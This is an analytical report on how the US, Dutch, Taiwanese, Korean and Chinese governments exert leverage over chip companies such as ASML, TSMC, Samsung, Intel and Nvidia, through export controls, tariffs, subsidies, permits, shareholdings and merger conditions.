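The paper's evidence comes from press reports and public statements, not interviews. Wennink said ASML's special position gave it "a place at the table", but a chief executive has good reasons to sound influential. The Dutch foreign ministry, which had an interest in the negotiations, helped to fund the paper, although its account of the Dutch government's control over ASML is unflattering.

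The two studies are mostly compatible because they cover different relationships. Dylan asks whether the Netherlands could change Washington's decisions, and Broeders and colleagues ask whether ASML could pursue its own interests. ASML could get money from the Dutch government and sell dozens of machines before a deadline, even though neither the company nor the Dutch government could stop the restrictions.

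They do disagree about why Washington held back. Broeders and colleagues think it had to be careful because companies such as Intel depend on ASML, while Dylan's interviewees mostly credit the administration's attitude to allies. Dylan's evidence is better on this point because it comes from people who took part in the decisions. But officials may have valued the alliance partly because it included ASML's home country.

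### What a smaller country would need

Dylan proposes three conditions that a middle power, meaning a country with some international weight but much less than the United States or China, must meet to have real leverage:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand the leading power's retaliation for long enough.

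The Netherlands clearly meets the first, but the second is harder to judge. If the Dutch stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to American companies and their suppliers, the American AI industry would eventually run short of advanced chips, and the loss could be far larger than ASML's entire revenue. But the Netherlands has a much smaller economy, and ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Dylan thinks the result would be mutually assured destruction at best.

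The Dutch fall short on the third condition. Washington could withhold Cymer's light sources or the software behind the machines' chips. It could also retaliate through finance or military protection, where the Netherlands has little to threaten in return. The Dutch could still slow a policy or bargain over its details, which requires much less leverage than winning a trade war.

The Netherlands might do better by acting with Germany, which supplies the lasers and mirrors for EUV machines, and Japan, which makes other chipmaking tools that are hard to replace. The United States would then have to threaten several allies at once. But the three countries would first have to agree on what they wanted, and each would be tempted to make its own deal.

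### Why some German suppliers had more room

Zeiss accounts for more than a quarter of ASML's costs, so Germany could probably stop EUV production too. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) examines how other German companies in the chip supply chain responded to American controls. It identifies 11 companies that make things China can't easily replace and studies three of them using annual reports, press coverage and commercial data on suppliers and facilities.

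| Company | What it supplies | Share of its assets in the United States | Share of revenue from China | Response to American controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Gases and chemicals | 64% | 13% | Invested in China and planned to buy fewer American materials |
| Siemens | Chip design software | 43% | 12% | Kept two Chinese distributors until Washington blacklisted them |
| SÜSS MicroTec | Chipmaking tools | 15% | About a third | Expanded in Taiwan and sought replacements for American suppliers |

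(The asset figures are long-term assets for Merck and Siemens and invested capital for SÜSS MicroTec.)

All three depended on American technology, and Siemens had to comply once Washington put its distributors on the Entity List in June 2023. But none did much more than the law required. SÜSS MicroTec's search for new suppliers is an example of the design-out that worried American officials. Design-out is easier for SÜSS MicroTec, which buys 6% of its supplies from North America, than for ASML, which would have to replace its EUV light source.

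Germann and colleagues attribute the resistance to the companies' ties to German carmakers. All three supply Infineon, which makes chips for cars and earns about a third of its revenue in China. If German suppliers openly sided with Washington, Beijing might punish Volkswagen or BMW. This is plausible, but the study has stronger evidence for the commercial ties than for the motive. SÜSS MicroTec's own Chinese sales are large enough to explain its behaviour, and it said it was expanding in Taiwan to meet demand from AI.

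ASML's shipments in late 2023 make it hard to accept Germann and colleagues' claim that ASML, unlike these companies, followed American sanctions "in law and in spirit". A better explanation for the difference is that Washington watches ASML more closely. BIS wrote its zero threshold for a narrow range of lithography machines and had no comparable rule for SÜSS MicroTec's products. A central position in the supply chain gives a company more to bargain with, but it also gives governments a stronger reason to control the company, so it may not always increase the company's autonomy.

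### Congress loses patience

The Biden administration's restraint towards allies may not last. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China. Existing controls covered only some of these machines (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

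Allies would have 150 days to adopt the same restrictions. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Washington would do this through the foreign direct product rule. A company that broke the rule could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology.

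The threat that Biden's officials held in reserve would then take effect automatically unless the Dutch acted. That would make it more credible, because the Dutch could no longer hope that an American official would hold back for the sake of the alliance. But it would also make compromise harder. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that allies may resent a mandate from Congress more than a negotiated deal, and that the Dutch and Japanese legislatures would have to do extensive work before their countries could join new DUV controls.

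The 150-day limit is tight by past standards. The Dutch took about five months to issue the first DUV rule, even though they had already agreed to it, and 11 months to match the American rule of October 2023.

The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Some repairs depend on skills that ASML's engineers learn only from experience, so Chinese factories would struggle to keep the machines running well without them. Congress could therefore undo part of what China gained from its buying rush in 2023.

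The Dutch have objected much more openly than they did in 2023. The foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls together. According to 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a senior European official said the White House had answered such complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative.

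Lawmakers removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. But they kept the nationwide limit on immersion DUV machines, the restriction that matters most to ASML. The Dutch either had less influence than the American companies or used it on a bill that was never going to protect their main interest.

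ASML could survive losing sales in China better now than in 2023. It expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and demand from AI helped raise its third-quarter profit to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, while JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%. ASML's growth elsewhere also weakens its argument that it needs China.

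ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. They have already started, but a ban would leave Chinese chipmakers with little choice but to buy Chinese machines, and their orders would give Chinese toolmakers the money and experience to improve.

Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to the following year. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. The Dutch may therefore be able to delay or soften the act, but they probably can't count on it being dropped.

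If the bill passes and the Netherlands refuses to match it, ASML could have Dutch permission to sell a machine to China and an American order not to. The Dutch government can't force ASML to make the sale. SWIFT sided with Washington when it faced a similar choice over Iranian banks in 2018. ASML would almost certainly do the same, because it depends on the United States for light sources and customers.

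## What do tariffs, subsidies, permits and shareholdings buy from TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel?

The US government has wanted more chip factories at home for years, but export controls like those that stop ASML from selling machines can't make companies build them. The US share of global chipmaking capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, and most of the advanced capacity is now in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. To change this, the US government has threatened tariffs, paid subsidies and taken shares in Intel. It has also used permits to limit what South Korean companies can do with the factories they own in China.

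### The tariff deal with Taiwan

In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower tariffs on Taiwanese goods in return for Taiwanese investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the agreement lists at least $250 billion of new direct investment by Taiwanese companies in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan also promised at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help more of its companies invest in the United States. The United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised Taiwanese chipmakers better terms under any future chip tariff.

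Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that the administration wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that Taiwan's chips could otherwise face tariffs of up to 100%, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026). The Commerce Department's fact sheet doesn't include the 40% target.

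Under the better terms, a Taiwanese company that is building American factories can import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the factories are finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times their capacity.

Suppose a company builds factories that can process 100,000 wafers a year. During construction, it can import chips from 250,000 wafers a year duty-free. Once the factories are finished, it can import 150,000 wafers' worth and make 100,000 in the United States, so its duty-free supply is still 250,000, but 40% of it is American-made. That matches Lutnick's percentage, though he was talking about Taiwan's whole output, and the allowance covers only what Taiwanese companies sell in the United States.

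A company that would rather manufacture in Taiwan has a reason to build slowly, because it keeps the larger allowance until construction ends. The Commerce Department can limit the delay, since the larger allowance applies only during an approved construction period.

Carrying out the threat of a 100% tariff would be expensive for Nvidia, Apple and AMD, which can't get their most advanced chips from anyone but TSMC and would have to pay much of the tariff themselves. The 25% chip tariff that the administration imposed in January applies mainly to chips on their way to China. The administration spared the American AI industry from that tariff, so it would probably hesitate to impose one of 100%.

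But Washington could also threaten Taiwan's other exporters. An American importer can replace a Taiwanese machine tool much more easily than a TSMC chip, so a high general tariff would hurt Taiwan more than it hurt the United States. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of linkage, in which a government uses its hold on one industry to get something from another.

The deal is weak because Taiwan's government promised money that belongs to companies. Taiwan's negotiator said the agreement sets no deadline for the $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan. The total includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025, as Lutnick acknowledged in Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026). At most $150 billion was therefore new.

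### What TSMC has promised and what it has built

TSMC has raised its pledge for Arizona several times, usually soon after Washington had offered or threatened something.

| Date | TSMC's total pledge | What Washington was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Restricting TSMC's sales to Huawei |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Offering a CHIPS Act award |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Threatening tariffs on chips |
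| July 2026 | $265 billion | Carrying out the agreement with Taiwan |
| December 2026 | $265 billion or $365 billion | Sending President Trump to a groundbreaking ceremony |

The last figure seems uncertain. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion at the ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026). A local outlet reported the same day that TSMC had confirmed its total was still $265 billion (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). TSMC has published no spending schedule that would settle the matter, and evidently it could please the president without first deciding how to count the $100 billion.

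The factories are a better measure. TSMC plans ten in Arizona, plus two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One of the ten is producing chips after more than six years.

| Factory | Status |
|---|---|
| First | In volume production since late 2024, with a 4-nanometre process |
| Second | Equipment due from late 2026; 3-nanometre production planned for the second half of 2027 |
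| Third | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Broke ground on 4 December 2026; no production date |
| Sixth to tenth | Planned |

(The equipment dates come from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and the details of the fifth factory from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).)

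Chen reports that the first factory contributes to TSMC's profits, but the whole plan will take a long time. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion this year on factories and equipment worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). If a third of that went to Arizona every year, TSMC would need about 13 years to spend $265 billion. Its annual spending will probably grow, but a president who wins such a pledge will still leave office long before TSMC fulfils it.

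#### Did the tariff threat cause the investment?

TSMC had good commercial reasons to expand somewhere, since demand for AI chips far exceeded what it could make. NIST (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy programme, published two explanations for the July pledge, each from a party with an obvious reason to give it. The department credited the Taiwan agreement, while Wei said that the investment would "support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers".

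Demand explains why TSMC needs more factories, but not why it puts them in Arizona. TSMC says manufacturing abroad costs more and could cut its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. On its 2025 revenue of $121.9 billion, that would be roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a year. A company choosing only by cost would build more in Taiwan, so politics probably influenced the location. TSMC's American customers may also want some production outside Taiwan, and they seem to be paying for it, since TSMC partly attributed its 2027 price increase to its overseas factories.

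A tax credit may also explain the timing. Companies can claim 35% of what they invest in American chip factories, but only if they begin construction before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory 27 days before the deadline. The July pledge of $100 billion was for four factories, or about $25 billion each, so the credit on one of them could be worth nearly $9 billion, more than TSMC's entire CHIPS Act grant of $6.6 billion. The tariff threat may have helped bring the factory to Arizona, but the credit gave TSMC a much stronger reason to start it in December.

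TSMC's American factories give Washington leverage as well as a supply of chips. Like SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, they are under American jurisdiction, so the US government can tax them, inspect them or give orders to their operators without Taiwan's consent. Each new factory therefore gives TSMC more to lose in a dispute with Washington.

### What Taiwan keeps at home

Taiwan's government also has power over TSMC, because the company needs its approval for large investments abroad, which it can refuse on national security grounds. Officials long followed an informal "N-1" rule, which kept TSMC's foreign factories at least one technology generation behind its best ones in Taiwan. In late 2025 they said they were moving to "N-2", a gap of two generations. TSMC also does its most important research in Taiwan.

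The rule has done Washington little harm so far, because TSMC's Arizona factories were running late anyway. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before it expects to do so in Arizona. It began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025 and planned to follow it with its A16 process. By the time Arizona reaches 3 nanometres, it should be about two generations behind Taiwan even without the rule.

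A14, a still more advanced process, will be a sharper test. TSMC expects to introduce it in Taiwan in 2028 and now also plans to make it in Arizona, though GeekRadar notes that the company has given no production date for the fifth factory. If A14 reaches Arizona within a year or two of its start in Taiwan, Taiwan's government will have given way to American pressure or to TSMC's customers. A five-year gap would suggest that the limit had held, or that building in Arizona was still slow.

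Taiwan guards this technology partly because of what its politicians call the "silicon shield", the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan because it can't do without Taiwanese chips, and that China would hesitate to attack because it needs them too. Critics of the Arizona factories argue that every wafer TSMC makes abroad weakens the shield.

One reply is that TSMC's Arizona factories still need Taiwan, because they use processes developed there and most of their suppliers have stayed there. Dan Kim, who was chief economist of the US government's CHIPS Program Office, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that Taiwanese suppliers told him to "come back when there is a third fab", because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. This reply will soon lose some of its force, since TSMC plans to start equipping its third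 Arizona factory next September.

It is also uncertain how much the shield ever protected Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and a government willing to start a war over it might also accept a chip shortage. The United States had strategic reasons to support Taiwan before it needed TSMC.

Factories abroad will probably weaken Taiwan's bargaining position before they affect its security. A war in the next few years would still cut the United States off from most of its advanced chips, so it has almost as much reason to prevent one as before. But in trade negotiations, American officials can already point to a factory in Phoenix that makes advanced chips profitably and ask for more like it. Taiwan gets something in return for each concession, such as a lower tariff, but it can't easily bring a factory back if Washington later raises the tariff.

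### What $39 billion could buy

Before the Trump administration tried tariffs, Congress set aside $39 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to help companies build chip factories in the United States. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced processors and 20% for the most advanced memory.

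| Company | Award, including any loans |
|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion |
| Intel | $7.9 billion |
| Micron | $6.4 billion |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion |
| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion |

The Commerce Department pays this money in stages, reimbursing each company for its spending as it reaches negotiated milestones, the last of which falls in 2033. This gives officials leverage over a company for as long as money remains unpaid. Recipients also agreed not to expand advanced chip production significantly in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the whole award if they do.

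#### Who had to wait for whom

Before the awards were final, the companies had some leverage of their own because they could delay factories that the government wanted quickly. Samsung announced a factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023, still without an award, it postponed full-scale production until 2025. Trade publications reported that it was urging the government to pay sooner. A month later, TSMC postponed its second Arizona factory by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its award as one reason.

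These delays may not have been bargaining tactics, since TSMC also struggled to find workers who could install its equipment, and local construction unions objected when it tried to bring specialists from Taiwan. Still, a company has little to lose by blaming a delay on the government if it can do so plausibly.

A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law. The prospect of a subsidy may have changed their plans. Or they may have wanted to expand anyway, in which case the government paid for some factories that they would have built without subsidies.

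#### Lutnick's attempt to get more for the same money

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to bring factories home. Lutnick then set out to renegotiate the awards. In June he told senators that a government contribution of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the percentages his predecessors had agreed to.

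TSMC met this standard without giving up any of its grant. The $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC planned to invest at the time of the award, but just under 4% of the $165 billion it later pledged. Micron also raised its planned investment enough to get below the limit, and received another $275 million.

Samsung has not followed them. Its $4.7 billion award is 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas. To lower that share to 4% and keep the full award, Samsung would have to promise to invest nearly $119 billion. As of July 2026 it had announced no such increase, and the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the administration had publicly cut or cancelled.

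The government's threat to reopen the contracts therefore produced large promises from two companies that already had strong reasons to expand. A target set as a percentage of promised investment is also easy to meet, because a company can change the percentage by announcing factories that it would not build until the 2030s and might never build.

#### What a former official thinks the money achieved

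Officials from the national security agencies asked Kim whether the CHIPS Act could free the United States from its dependence on China and Taiwan. He told them that it couldn't with $39 billion, and that it might with $3 trillion, but he didn't see why anyone would want to. By his account, chip companies spend about $150 billion a year on factories and equipment. The programme's whole budget is about 5% of what they would spend over five years at that rate.

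He would judge the programme instead by how quickly the United States could recover from losing its foreign suppliers. Qualifying a product at a new factory, which means adjusting the process until the factory can make it reliably, takes two to three years. Even a small American factory shortens the recovery if it has already qualified some products. Kim says that TSMC's Arizona factory now produces 4-nanometre chips with competitive yields (the share of chips that work), and that this gave TSMC the confidence to build more.

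Kim helped to run the programme and once worked for SK Hynix, so he has reasons to think well of both the government and the companies. But he readily admits that the office couldn't properly support the companies that make chemicals and other materials for chip factories, and that it left out conventional packaging. It also chose not to set production targets, partly because the companies weren't willing to build that much capacity at once.

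His account also helps explain why SK Hynix received so little. Memory chips follow common standards, so a buyer can switch between Korean and American suppliers, and Kim was content to leave much of that production with allies. TSMC makes processors to each customer's design, so buyers can't switch suppliers in this way.

A subsidized factory still needs customers. Intel received the second-largest award and still postponed its new factory in Ohio from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. In July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more buyers. By contrast, by December 2025 TSMC was moving production at its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because its customers wanted more AI chips.

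Other parts of the government can also undo what a subsidy achieves. In September 2025, immigration agents detained hundreds of South Korean workers at a battery plant under construction in Georgia. Kim recalled a Korean commentator saying that the United States "wants our money and our technology, but they don't want us". Samsung and SK Hynix need to bring Korean specialists to their American sites, so the raid made it harder to finish the projects the government was subsidizing.

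### American permits for Korean factories in China

Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary memory in Wuxi and has a flash memory factory in Dalian. The companies built these sites over many years and can't move them. The factories rely on American machines and spare parts, so the US government can decide whether they keep up with the rest of the industry.

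When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year exemption. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made them "validated end users", which let their Chinese factories receive approved American equipment indefinitely without separate licences. In August 2025, BIS announced it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

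That could have meant an application for every shipment, and a factory may need thousands of parts a year. In December 2025 Washington instead approved each company's supply for 2026 in advance, so the companies had to seek new approval for 2027.

Replacing indefinite permits with annual ones gives Washington more leverage even if officials approve every request. BIS used to have to decide to stop supplies, publish the decision and defend it to an ally, but now it can stop them by leaving an application unanswered. Samsung and SK Hynix also have to tell BIS each year what they plan to install, which gives the US government regular information about two of the largest memory operations in China.

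Much like Nvidia with its unsold H20s, the companies have already spent the money, and their factories are worth far less without Washington's permission. If they refused an American demand, they could keep running the equipment they had, but it would gradually fall behind.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. Memory is already scarce, and a long interruption in Wuxi or Xi'an would worsen the shortage for American buyers and send customers to China's memory makers. Washington can therefore use the permits to hold back the factories' technology much more credibly than it can threaten to close them.

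It is less clear what else Washington has gained from the permits. Limiting upgrades serves its aim of keeping advanced chipmaking out of China. Annual approvals also let officials withhold permits if Samsung or SK Hynix invests less in the United States than Washington wants, but neither government has publicly linked the permits to investment. Samsung's unchanged plans for Texas suggest that any such pressure has been mild or hasn't worked.

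The permits also make the CHIPS Act's China condition less significant. SK Hynix accepted limits on some of its most important factories in return for an award of about $1 billion, half of it a loan. But American export controls already prevented it from expanding advanced production in China, so the condition probably added little further restriction.

#### High-bandwidth memory

BIS went further in December 2024 and began requiring licences to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. It used the foreign direct product rule, so the requirement applies to HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Washington decided that Chinese companies couldn't have this HBM, although Samsung and SK Hynix answer first to the South Korean government.

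The rule covers memory that the companies sell separately. Memory already attached to a processor falls under the rules for processors, so Nvidia could later send China the H20 and H200 with their HBM in place. Chinese chip designers therefore have to find HBM for their own processors, while buyers of an approved American chip get it with the chip.

Samsung had more to lose from the ban on HBM sales to China than SK Hynix, which was selling nearly all its HBM to Nvidia and other customers outside China. Neither company had much reason to resist for long, because in a shortage both can sell China's share to other customers. If HBM became plentiful, the same ban would cost the Korean companies significant revenue, and their government would have more reason to object.

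### Washington as Intel's shareholder

Intel is the only American company that designs advanced processors and makes them in its own leading-edge factories. It has fallen behind TSMC and struggles to attract outside customers, so it doesn't hold a chokepoint. Washington wants it to survive as an American alternative, and in August 2025 the government became its largest shareholder.

Court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit show how this happened, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which is based on WIRED's reporting. In early August Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met him in the Oval Office on 11 August. Later a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce a deal that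 Friday. Shapiro accepted that Intel's directors could refuse, but warned that a refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The directors received a summary of his remarks.

Intel's board minutes record that the proposed terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel gave the government 9.9% of its shares, and the government released $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act.

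Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Whether he was right depends on how likely Intel was to receive the grants without the deal. Intel had to reach its milestones first, and it had just postponed its factory in Ohio by years. The deal released Intel from the milestones for its commercial factories and brought it $5.7 billion almost at once. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, says that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the money. A hearing on Intel's motion to dismiss the case was due on 10 December.

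Both descriptions can be partly true. Intel got cash sooner and with fewer conditions, but its directors accepted within two days an offer they had found unattractive, after a government lawyer had warned them about refusing. Judged by who changed course, this is one of the clearest cases of a state directing a chip company, though Intel had very little to bargain with. Intel needed customers most, and Shapiro told it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

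#### How much control the shares give

The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In exchange for its shares, it gave up a contract that specified what Intel had to build, including the milestones that tied government money to particular factories. The shares mostly give it a portion of Intel's profits.

One term does limit what Intel can do. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage Intel from selling that business. The penalty for selling grows as Intel's share price rises. At the early November price of about $55, the government could buy up to 240.5 million shares for about $8.4 billion less than they were worth, at the expense of the other shareholders. At June's record of about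 $141, the discount would have been about $29 billion.

Taiwan and the United States direct TSMC and Intel mainly by regulating and paying them, and owning shares adds little. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC and has a representative on its board, which gives it more formal influence than Washington has over Intel. Yet when Taiwan wants to keep its best technology at home, it relies on its power to approve investments abroad rather than on its vote. Washington also got what it wanted from Intel before it owned any shares in the company.

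#### A reason to protect the company

Ownership may have changed the government's interests more than Intel's behaviour. The government's 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November (Phillips 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). That still left it with a gain of about $15 billion, far more than its share of Nvidia's sales to China. An administration that boasts about such a gain has a reason to keep the share price up.

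The US government can help Intel by raising tariffs on imported chips, directing military orders to it or encouraging other American companies to use its factories. In September 2025, the month after the government agreed to take a stake in Intel, Nvidia agreed to develop products with the company. The timing doesn't show that officials arranged this, since Nvidia also benefits from having an alternative to TSMC. But any company that needs an export licence now knows that the government issuing it owns a large part of Intel.

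Washington's stake in Intel also conflicts with its policy towards TSMC. Intel's best argument to customers was that it could make advanced chips in the United States. Every factory that TSMC opens in Phoenix weakens that argument, because Apple or Nvidia can then buy American-made chips from the company they already trust. Yet Washington is using tariffs, grants and tax credits to help bring TSMC, Intel's strongest competitor, to Arizona, where Intel has some of its own most advanced factories. So far, the government seems to want American factories more than a profit on its Intel shares, since it would keep TSMC out if it cared only about the shares.

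The administration has sought other stakes case by case. In January 2026 it proposed to give USA Rare Earth, which aims to produce minerals and magnets, $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for shares. It had also agreed in principle to invest in xLight, a start-up working on a new light source for EUV machines. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips and has a CHIPS Act award of $1.6 billion, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. These companies need money or customers, and none of them holds a chokepoint in AI chips. TSMC received the largest award and has promised Washington investment, but has given it no shares.

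## Can China use the same firms against Washington?

TSMC has to follow rules from both Washington and Taipei, but the two governments are partners and usually let it satisfy both. Nvidia sells in the United States and China, whose governments want opposite things from it. Beijing's power over American policy comes from controlling access to Chinese customers and to some materials that the whole chip industry needs. It owns no part of Nvidia and doesn't control the company's export licences.

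### What Nvidia promised in return for Mellanox

In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. By the end of the year, only China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), still had to approve the deal. Companies with a major presence in China need SAMR's approval to merge even if neither is Chinese (Fortune, 2024).

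SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020, two months before the companies' deadline, and imposed seven conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' equipment. It also had to let customers stockpile its products for up to a year, which SAMR had never required in a merger. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, interprets the stockpiling condition partly as protection against tighter American export controls, which arrived two and a half years later.

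SAMR kept two of the seven conditions secret. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, seems to have disclosed one of them in December 2026, when he told Congress that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel (ABC News, *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology*, 2026). He believed SAMR feared that moving them to the United States could cut Chinese customers off from the technology.

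Teter also said that Nvidia had already planned to keep the engineers in Israel. If so, Beijing didn't change what Nvidia did in 2020, although Nvidia was no longer free to change that plan. The promise also gave Chinese customers little protection, because the foreign direct product rule can cover equipment from Israel that relies on American technology.

Beijing can also stop a deal by doing nothing. In 2023 Intel abandoned its purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, because it couldn't get Chinese approval, even though its chief executive had visited China to lobby for the deal. Intel badly needed Tower's long experience of making chips for outside customers, so Beijing's inaction also set back Washington's hopes for Intel.

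### How Nvidia's obedience became an offence

Nvidia's promise to supply Chinese customers without discrimination conflicts with the American controls of October 2022, which require a licence to sell its best chips to China. Nvidia has obeyed the controls. In December 2024, a week after the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, China's market regulator (SAMR) opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

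In September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both China's anti-monopoly law and the terms of the Mellanox approval, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The timing suggests that competition was not Beijing's only concern.

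Nvidia later said in regulatory filings that the finding concerned its compliance with American export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). If that is right, Nvidia can't fully obey both governments. Since April 2026 it has been able to ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but they stay in force until SAMR agrees.

The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's previous-year revenue, according to Caixin Global (2025). Nvidia's maximum fine would be more than $20 billion if SAMR counted worldwide sales, and much less if it counted only sales in China. SAMR had not announced a final decision as of early December 2026. The open case may be more useful to Beijing than a fine, because Beijing can offer to close the case as part of a negotiation and can collect a fine only once.

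Beijing has still not made Nvidia break an American rule, and its chances of doing so are shrinking. H20 sales made up about 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. By October 2026, licensed sales to China were down to 2%. It would be reckless for Nvidia to risk its American business for so small a share. Washington's controls and Beijing's own refusal to let Nvidia's chips in have therefore both weakened Beijing's leverage over the company.

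Nvidia's hopes for the Chinese market could still help Beijing indirectly by giving the company a reason to lobby against export controls. But Nvidia's interests don't always match Beijing's. For example, Beijing has pressed Washington to allow more sales of HBM, and Nvidia has little reason to help its Chinese competitors get it.

### Back doors and import quotas

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip, hidden features that would let an outsider monitor or disable it. Nvidia denied that its products had any (Fortune, 2025). The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress wanted chips to report their location, but the regulator published no evidence that the H20 could do so.

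The accusation gave Chinese companies a security reason not to buy the H20, and officials discouraged them from ordering it. The accusation also left Nvidia with a problem it can't easily solve, because the location checks it announced in November 2026 may reassure Congress but will make its chips look more suspicious in Beijing.

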